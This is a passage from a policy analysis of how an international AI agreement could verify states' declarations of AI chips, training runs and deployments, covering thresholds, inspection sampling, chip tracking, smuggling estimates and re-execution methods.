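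The safest rule is probably to let declarations overlap. The host state would list the chips, the operator's home state would list its companies' foreign sites, and the developer's state would report the training runs. Duplicates would be easy to remove if all the lists used the same serial numbers. The overlap would also give verifiers two declarations of the same site to compare.

### Where to draw the line

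An agreement needs a size below which nobody has to report, because no state would want to declare every gaming computer. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They count together chips that are in the same place, share a fast connection, or work on the same task. Three standard servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would be above that size.

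The proposal sets two main limits for training runs. Anyone could carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the technical body. States would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and get them approved. Larger runs would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. The upper limit is quite low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24.

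The chip limit and the FLOP limits are meant to work together. The time a cluster needs for a training run is:

Time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that the cluster actually reaches. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent utilisation:

- 16 H100s need 10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about five years.
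- 1,000 H100s need 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

A banned run would take five years on 16 undeclared chips, by which time the model would probably be out of date, but with 1,000 undeclared chips it could finish before the next quarterly update of the register.

Scher and colleagues get two years rather than five for the same 16 chips, because they assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit calculations, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The draft counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so two years is the better figure for a determined cheater.

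The limits also leave a gap between them. The draft bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Under the researchers' assumptions, 16 chips could reach that limit in about 73 days. Developers have released the weights of many powerful models, so a cheater could download one and train it past the limit on a cluster too small to appear in any register.

Other proposals set much higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only four of the eight proposals give numbers. One is by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts their limits on hardware speed into H100s. The last column applies the formula, again at 40 percent utilisation, to the largest cluster each proposal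 would leave unregulated.

| Proposal | Clusters regulated above | Clusters banned above | Training runs regulated above | Training runs banned above | Time for an unregulated cluster to reach a banned run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No limit given | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given | 10^25 FLOP | Can't be calculated |
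| Miotti and colleagues | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 790 years |
| Aguirre | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 79 years |

"Regulated" means monitored in the draft by Scher and colleagues and licensed in the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. The proposals' thresholds for banning training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. The two stricter proposals would ban the example run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the other two would require a licence for it.

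The caps on cluster size also affect how much inspectors have to do. The largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would allow would take about eight years to complete a run large enough to be banned. The largest that Aguirre would allow would take less than ten months, so inspectors would have to monitor its activity closely.

A low threshold covers more compute but makes the register much longer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 have more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Most of these probably contain few AI chips, but someone would have to check each one. A threshold of 16 chips would include university departments and small companies that have never dealt with an arms inspector, and many of them would probably forget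 to report.

One option is to register the largest clusters first. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues suggest registering clusters with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents on the first day, those with 1,000 by day 10, those with 100 by day 100, and those with 16 in the second year. The full schedule runs longer than the 120 days in the draft itself. Except for the very largest clusters, the deadlines roughly match the time each size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, so most clusters would be registered before they could finish a banned run. But a state would have longer to hide its smaller clusters.

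### Reporting duties that already exist

Several governments already require companies to report some of this information. These reports go to a company's own regulator or to the public, and no rival government checks them, but they give some idea of how well companies fill in such forms.

The EU's energy reports are the best test of such declarations so far. The operator of any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment has to report to an EU database, either directly or through a national scheme. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, the first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every May. The threshold corresponds to roughly 500 H100s, at about one kilowatt each. But the reports cover matters such as energy and water use, not the number of AI chips.

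About 770 data centers reported in the first year, roughly 36 percent of those legally required to, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. That percentage depends on an estimate of how many data centers were eligible. The rest did not report, even though their operators had no military programme to hide. A large gap in a state's first AI declaration could easily result from confusion or neglect, and a verifier would have trouble telling this from cheating.

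Companies and officials also treat this seemingly dull information as confidential. The European Commission publishes data centers' energy data only in aggregate. Charis Papaevangelou asked it for figures on individual data centers, then narrowed the request to anonymised figures after the Commission raised concerns about commercial secrets. In July 2026 the Commission published a revised draft of a mandatory sustainability label for data centers, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. The label would use the energy database as one of its main sources.

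The EU's AI Act comes closer to a declaration of computing. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", though the Commission is reviewing this threshold, according to its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The developer must notify the Commission, with evidence, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. If the Commission discovers an unreported model, it can classify the model as a systemic risk itself. It must also publish a list of models in this category. A European notice can arrive after the threshold has been crossed, whereas Scher and colleagues would want the report before training starts.

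The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal questions later that month. Some went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could help it find models that nobody has reported. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

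The AI Act also sets rules for "high-risk" applications, including systems used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and provides for an EU database of them. But the EU has postponed the main requirements for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act exempts military systems, which are the ones a rival state would most want to know about.

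Rules elsewhere cover other parts of a declaration:

| Reporting duty | What companies report | Threshold | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models that may pose systemic risks | 10^25 FLOP | Applies since August 2025, enforced since August 2026 |
| EU energy reporting | Energy and water use of data centers | 500 kilowatts | First reports due September 2024 |
| US executive order on AI | Large training runs, and the location and computing power of large clusters | 10^26 FLOP for most models, 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
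| California's SB 53 | Safety plans and serious incidents | 10^26 FLOP | Took effect January 2026 |
| China's generative AI filings | Public AI services, including their training data and safety tests | Influence on public opinion, not computing power | Began August 2023 |
| OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework | Voluntary public answers about how companies manage AI risks | None | Opened February 2025 |

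The revoked American order came closest to requiring a declaration of chips. It required companies to report any cluster of roughly 100,000 H100s or more, with its location and total computing power. None of the other duties in the table requires a list of AI chips, even though such a list is the least sensitive of the four forms. A government that agreed to declare its chips would therefore probably first have to order its companies to report them. Scher and colleagues also treat company reporting as the foundation of their register.

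## Checking the declared stock of chips

Inspectors can check whether a declaration of chips is correct by visiting the declared sites and comparing the list with the chips in the racks. To check whether it is complete, they also need to know how many chips the world's factories have made and where those chips went.

### Counting on site

Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips at one site. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe inspections of American chips sold abroad, and a visit to check a declaration could follow nearly the same steps:

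1. Before the visit, the operator sends the inspectors its serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet them.
2. The inspectors pick chips at random from the list.
3. At the site, they find each chip, read its serial number and check that it works.
4. They photograph what they find and report any gaps.

The third step matters because labels are easy to fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to prosecutors, the smugglers prepared for an inspection by setting up replica servers that didn't work but had the right labels and serial numbers.

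A better test is to switch the chip on and have it identify itself, which is called attestation. Advanced AI chips each contain a unique secret key, which they can use to answer a challenge that no replica could answer. Attestation takes longer than reading a serial number off a sticker, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then confirming with attestation.

### How many chips to check

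Inspectors don't need to look at all 100,000 chips. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips are missing and the inspectors check *n* at random, then:

Chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the declared chips are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one gap. The size of the stock hardly matters, so 300 checks would work about as well on a list of a million chips.

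The formula holds only if the operator can't predict which chips the inspectors will pick, inspectors always notice when a chip is missing, and nobody moves chips during the count. If a replica fooled the inspectors half the time, the chance of finding a gap would fall to 78 percent. To stop the operator from borrowing chips from another site, inspectors would have to arrive at short notice and either visit several sites at once or halt all transfers until they had finished. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert in law, criticises an American bill for allowing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or unannounced.

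One percent of 100,000 is also a lot of chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Finding smaller gaps takes many more checks:

| Chips missing from a list of 100,000 | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 16 | About 17,000 |

The last row uses the threshold of 16 chips proposed by Scher and colleagues. Random checks work well for catching a state that has diverted a large part of its stock, but they are likely to miss one that has taken two servers.

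A mismatch between the register and the chips at a site doesn't prove cheating, because the operator may have replaced chips since the last update. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the operator of a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 110 in the 90 days between updates to the register. If the operator hadn't yet recorded them, 300 random checks would have about a 28 percent chance of finding at least one.

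### Seals, cameras and returned chips

A count starts to go out of date when the inspectors leave. They can seal each rack so that opening it visibly breaks the seal, and then check only the seals on their next visit. But technicians have to open racks for repairs, so someone would need to record and explain each broken seal.

Cameras can cover the time between visits. The IAEA already watches nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering. For data centers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who interfered with one would appear on the other. They worry that an operator could replace the live picture with AI-generated video. One remedy is to add laser scanners that detect movement around the racks, since a cheater would have to fake two kinds of signal. Another is to have staff carry a camera through the building while an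 inspector gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video check as moderately effective and in-person visits as highly effective.

They also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If a company in Singapore had secretly sold its chips to China, it would struggle to get one back in time. The method would be much less useful for checking a state's declaration, because a chip from an undeclared site elsewhere in China could easily reach an office in Beijing within two days. The inspectors there couldn't tell which building it had come from.

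### Following chips from factory to scrap

A registry could follow each chip from the factory until an inspector certifies its destruction. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tracking new chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Both parties to each handover would need to record it, so that the last registered holder would have to account for any missing chip.

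The first part of this chain is fairly easy to watch because so few companies are involved. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Verifiers could compare these companies' records. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory and a packaging plant has received 8 million stacks, the plant can't have finished more than a million chips. If it registered only 900,000, it would have to account for the other 800,000 stacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, already estimates what share of the world's advanced wafers, packaging and memory each leading chip designer uses.

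The chips become harder to track after they leave the factory. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, but others buy from server makers or small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think it would be impractical to trace every sale. They rate checks of export documents as the least effective way to verify location, partly because documents are easy to forge.

The US government doesn't have a full registry even for American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has records of licences and shipments. From these it can total the chips a customer has received, but it can't tell how many are in the customer's building today. Some approved foreign data centers already have to keep inventories and report twice a year. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a rule issued on 16 November 2026 also requires exporters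 to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Reports like these could become the first entries in a registry.

### Locating chips by signal delay

A chip can also help to show where it is. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip answers with its secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so:

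Maximum distance = round-trip delay × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 km away if the signal travelled over fibre, or 750 km if it could have travelled by radio, which is faster. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. The method can therefore distinguish between distant countries but can't identify a building. The response time to a server in Singapore wouldn't show whether a chip was there or just across the border in Malaysia.

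Ordinary internet traffic takes detours, which makes chips look farther away than they are. If a verifier allowed for this by accepting answers within 20 milliseconds, a chip 2,000 km away could pass by using a fast private line. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that hackers could take over the landmarks, and they suggest placing more landmarks near countries where smuggling is likely and registering each chip at a specific location. Chips in a warehouse or on a ship can't answer.

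The method looks cheap, as Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software inside the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Engineers have made a rudimentary version work on H100s. Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from its communication delays with Nvidia's own servers. This software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

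Congress may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, the bill that Rehman criticises, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department could choose signal delay, or settle for inspections or statements from companies. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to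 attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the package.

Even if the bill becomes law, it will cover only chips sent abroad. About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A system for checking declarations would have to cover those chips too. China would be unlikely to accept responses that only an American company's servers could confirm, so the two sides would probably need landmarks that both had inspected. Chips on a closed military network still couldn't respond, so inspectors would have to visit them.

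### Comparing the total with world production

To look for chips that were never on the list, verifiers can use much the same sum as nuclear inspectors use for plutonium:

Expected stock = stock at the last count + chips made in the country + imports − exports − chips retired

If the state declares fewer chips than this, it has to explain the difference. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to compare the number of chips produced with the number that have a known owner:

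| | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 |
| Attributed to Chinese companies as a group | 1.12 |
| Attributed to other owners | 3.36 |

About 4.5 million chips remain after subtracting those of the named companies. They belong to "other owners", a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

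The totals are given in "chips", but they match Epoch AI's figures in H100-equivalents. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* converts each chip by comparing its top speed in 8-bit calculations with an H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a million H100-equivalents could be about 435,000 TPUv7s. Inspectors would need to know the type of each chip to compare a count with such totals.

The upper limit is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its totals on company revenue, analysts' estimates and media reports, and most of its margins of error span a factor of about two. If the world total were 5 percent too low, another million H100-equivalents would be uncounted. The data also leave out smaller chip designers and don't subtract retired chips. They identify chips' owners but not their locations, so a chip with a known owner could still be in an undeclared building. Verifiers with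 access to factory records could do much better.

The table's figures are for the end of 2025 and are already out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about a tenth of the table's total.

To check one country, verifiers also need good trade records, and two governments' records of the same trade can differ widely. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers this gap consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. Verifiers could find the gap only by comparing both countries' figures, which is a good reason to have both the sender and the receiver declare each shipment.

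### What the smuggling cases show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had still reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch reached this number in two ways. First, its researchers added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling brought the total to about 530,000. Then they estimated how many dealers in China were selling smuggled chips and how many chips each sold, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but the first depends heavily on a guess that the authorities and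 journalists had noticed about a quarter of the smuggling. That guess was partly based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the most useful case for designing inspections. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to news reports that Epoch quotes, leaving more than a third unaccounted for. Yet Financial Express' *Inside Nvidia's Jensen Huang Ouster* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Nvidia had said its own visits gave it no reason to suspect diversion. Inspectors who see racks full of working chips may well be satisfied unless they know how many should be there.

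Epoch's estimate allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Singapore's home affairs ministry says its own case concerns suspected false declarations about server purchases and exports, according to Financial Express' *Inside Nvidia's $600 billion crisis*.

Smuggling is an imperfect test of how well an AI agreement would work. The United States has been trying to track its chips through other countries without a full registry, while a declaration system would have one, along with the right to inspect. But a government that wanted to hide chips would have far more resources than a smuggling ring.

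Uncertainty about smuggling would make a Chinese declaration hard to judge today. Epoch's estimate of 1.12 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies doesn't include smuggled chips. Adding the range for smuggling gives a total between 1.4 and 2.7 million. If China declared 1.5 million and had 2.5 million, estimates like these couldn't show that the declaration was false.

Another estimate somewhat supports the middle of the range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.8 million in April 2026, including computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the time, ChinaTalk thought more than a third of China's compute was rented, which would leave less than 1.9 million in China. Epoch's central estimates add up to about 1.8 million. But the two estimates aren't fully independent, because both draw on the same earlier study of smuggling in 2024.

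### Old chips and Chinese chips

Any registry would start with millions of chips already in use. Epoch's sales data go back only to 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers it covers. A state could support its first declaration with invoices and customs forms, and Nvidia could supply the serial numbers of the chips it had sold. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to document, since their paperwork was often false from the start.

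Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip went into the registry, verifiers would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the beginning. Chips made before the registry would also make up a shrinking share of the total. Epoch finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, after one year the older chips would account for 40 percent of all the AI compute ever sold, after two years 16 percent, and after three years 6 percent. But a hidden cluster could still train the same models until its chips wore out, and better methods could make it more useful. At this rate of growth, each year without a registry adds more unregistered compute than all previous years combined.

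Chips made in China are a separate problem because outsiders can't see the factory records. In April, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimated this year's output of Huawei's leading AI chip, the Ascend 910C, at between 300,000 and 600,000.

Hiding a whole factory for advanced chips would be hard, at least for now. A more practical way to cheat would be to understate how many working chips a known factory makes. Many processors fail their tests, and only the factory knows how many. Suppose it makes a million and reports that 40 percent passed. If 50 percent actually passed, it would have 100,000 undeclared chips. To detect this, inspectors would have to watch the tests or count the rejects.

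These chips are still a small part of the world total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. They matter much more within China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there by early 2026. ChinaTalk reports that much of Huawei's production still relied on a stockpile of parts that TSMC had made before export controls tightened. TSMC's old records could help verifiers check how many chips Huawei made from that stockpile, but not how many it makes from Chinese parts.

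## Checking declared training and deployment runs

Suppose inspectors have visited a site and found all 10,000 chips that the state declared. The state also declared that these chips trained a language model from 1 March to 8 June, using 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspectors now need evidence that the run took place as described.

In most proposals, the verifier repeats parts of the training calculation, which researchers call re-execution. The developer records the data, settings and intermediate results. The verifier then picks a few parts at random, repeats them, and checks the results against the record. Re-execution also works for deployment, where the verifier gives the declared model the same input the deployed model received and compares the answers.

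### Snapshots and training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a protocol that much of the later work builds on. The weights of a large model don't fit on one chip, so developers spread them over many, and each chip always holds a piece of the model in training. The protocol works like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in control software, or firmware, briefly stops the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's storage.
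2. The firmware computes a hash of this snapshot and stores it on the chip. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a file, but it is practically impossible to find a different file with the same code.
3. The owner keeps a training record. It contains the settings, the data in order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model from regular points in the run.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
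5. For every hash, the owner has to supply the record of the run that produced the snapshot.
6. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks that the result is close to the second checkpoint.
7. If the record passes, the verifier uses it to work out how much computing the run took, which data went in, and whether the run broke any rules.

An owner who can't explain a snapshot is in the same position as a company that can't show its auditor the receipts.

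Shavit also gives a formula for the number of chips to inspect in each round:

Chips per round = [log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *q*)] × (*T*ₘ ÷ *T*)

*q* = [*H* ÷ (*a* × *T* × *C*)] × (1 − e^(−*f* × *T*ₘ))

Here *p* is the desired chance of catching a violation, and *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot. *H* is the size of the run in FLOP, *a* is the FLOP one chip can do in a day, *T* is the length of the run in days, and *C* is the number of chips the owner has. Each chip saves *f* snapshots a day on average, and inspectors visit every *T*ₘ days.

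Take an owner with 100,000 H100s who secretly spends a year on a run of about 10^25 FLOP. The chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, and the inspectors come every 30 days and want a 90 percent chance of catching the run:

- At full speed, the run needs about 314 chips, or 0.314 percent of the stock.
- Each of those chips has a 95 percent chance (1 − e^−3) of having saved a snapshot in the past 30 days.
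- A randomly chosen chip therefore holds an incriminating snapshot with a probability of about 0.298 percent.
- Log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.00298) is about 771, so the inspectors have to check 771 chips over the year, or about 63 per round.

Smaller runs take much more work to find. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the same formula gives about 7,600 chips a year.

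These figures are too high for real chips, which don't run at full speed. At 40 percent utilisation, the cheater would need two and a half times as many chips, and about 310 inspections would be enough to catch the larger run. But the figures are too low for runs that end below twice the legal limit. The formula doesn't cover those runs, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. To catch a run that only just exceeded the limit, inspectors would have to check about twice as many chips.

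Shavit also estimated how many inspections it would take to find a secret run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. By Epoch AI's count, the world had about two thirds of the computing power Shavit assumed at the end of 2025, and it has probably passed the full amount since.

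The protocol depends on firmware that owners can't replace, and Shavit warned that many chips already sold lack the security features for this. The firmware also can't easily distinguish training a model from other workloads such as climate simulation, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. Above all, the verifier has to be able to recognise a forged record. Shavit left this as an open problem but suggested rules that would help, such as requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a public formula. This would prevent a developer from presenting the last stretch of a long run as a complete short one.

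### Which data trained the model

Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested ways to recognise forged records. They trained a small version of the language model GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and saved a checkpoint after every 1,000 of its 18,000 training steps. They also used published checkpoints of the Pythia models, the largest of which had a billion weights.

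They found that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen and then gradually forgets it. This gives the verifier a cheap test:

Memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the declared text

If the developer trained on a piece of text between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, the model's memorisation of that text should jump at the tenth. To check this, the verifier only has to run the model on the text, which takes much less computing than training it again. Testing 1 percent of the data at every checkpoint took about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. This figure excludes re-running suspicious stretches of the training, which the verifier would still need to do.

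Choi and colleagues also made the order of the data depend on a hash of the whole dataset. If a developer changes even one item, the declared order changes completely and no longer matches what the model memorised.

The tests caught records that joined two separate runs, records with invented checkpoints, and records that claimed more data than the developer had used. They were weaker against hidden extra data, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't have. Re-executing a stretch of training revealed extra data even when it made up only 5 percent of that stretch, but the verifier had to choose the right stretch, so modest additions in a few places would get through. Such additions hardly matter for a rule on the size of training runs, but they could matter a great deal for a rule against certain kinds of data, since a few examples can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

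The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the developer can't fix the data in advance. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training leading models. The experiments were also tiny. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so the GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, some five million times less than the example run. The memorisation effect was clearer in the larger Pythia models, which is somewhat encouraging.

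### Getting exactly the same result

In 2023, researchers expected that re-running a training run would give only roughly the same weights. If so, a verifier has to accept small differences, and a cheater may be able to hide something in them.

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips do many additions in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and the number of tasks running together.

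Developers can fix the order of calculations so that a single wrong digit is evidence of a false record. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) did this for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The developer seals the records with hashes before the auditor picks random steps to repeat. The researchers repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched.

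Even if an auditor can reproduce training steps exactly, they will miss the cheating unless they repeat at least one false step. In a run of 200 steps, an auditor who checks 10 at random has a 5 percent chance of finding a false step if there is one, 23 percent if there are five and 41 percent if there are ten. Xia and colleagues instead checked more of the steps where the developer's own figures looked unusual. Compared with random checks, this cut the auditor's time by 49 and 67 percent for two kinds of cheating with the learning rate (a setting for how much each step changes the model). It took 38 percent longer when the developer had skipped steps, because the skipped steps didn't look unusual. The researchers also used their knowledge of the false steps to decide how many checks to make, which a real auditor couldn't do. Random checks seem the safer default for a verifier who doesn't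 know what kind of cheating to expect.

A verifier may also want to repeat the work on a different type of chip. This is harder, but the company Gensyn has shown that it is possible. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights that Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat any step on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get exactly the same result. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take far too long, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

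Training took about five times as long as it would have with ordinary optimised software. At that rate, the 100-day example run would take 500 days on the same chips. The actual run was small, at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Making results repeatable on a single type of chip appears to add much less overhead. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports little loss of speed from the software that makes its V4 models' results repeatable. Cankaya adds that developers of leading models already prefer such software for training because it makes runs more stable and easier to reproduce. A state would probably accept this approach more readily than a fivefold overhead, but the verifier would then need some of the same chips.

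### Checking deployed models

In a deployment entry, a state might declare that a cluster was used throughout June to answer customers' questions with a particular model. To check this, the verifier needs a log of the questions and answers. Rerunning the model on a logged answer takes less computing time than generating the answer did, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once, while the model originally had to generate them one by one.

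Language models choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having the operator and the verifier use the same seed, the number that determines the random choices. More than 98 percent of the tokens then match exactly. The verifier adds up the mismatches and compares the total with what honest operators produce.

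With 300 tokens, this method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version with its weights rounded to 4 bits. It was less reliable at detecting small changes, such as a slight increase in the randomness of one model's answers when the operator and the verifier used different chips. The method should therefore work well for catching an operator who has swapped the model, but the mismatches it has to tolerate leave some room for hidden messages or hidden work.

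Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to remove that room. In tests with common, unmodified software on Nvidia chips, the results were almost always identical down to the last bit if the conditions were the same. The operator has to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the model is divided among the chips
- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips process together at each step

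Most of these details rarely change, and the batch size adds one number per step. The rounding errors then act as a fingerprint. If an operator adds secret work to a batch, the rounding in the declared answers may change. This doesn't always work, because some batch sizes produce the same rounding. One of the models tested also gave varying results because part of its software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

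Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. It reproduced the building blocks of a model with 4 billion weights without error. A verifier could use such a program without owning or trusting any of the operator's chips. If an operator falsifies 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that this many checks a day, at 6,000 tokens each, would need about three server processors by a simple count of operations, and probably at least ten times as many in practice. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed was much more pessimistic, putting the overhead of imitating AI chips at around 10,000 times. The program doesn't yet cover training or other makers' chips.

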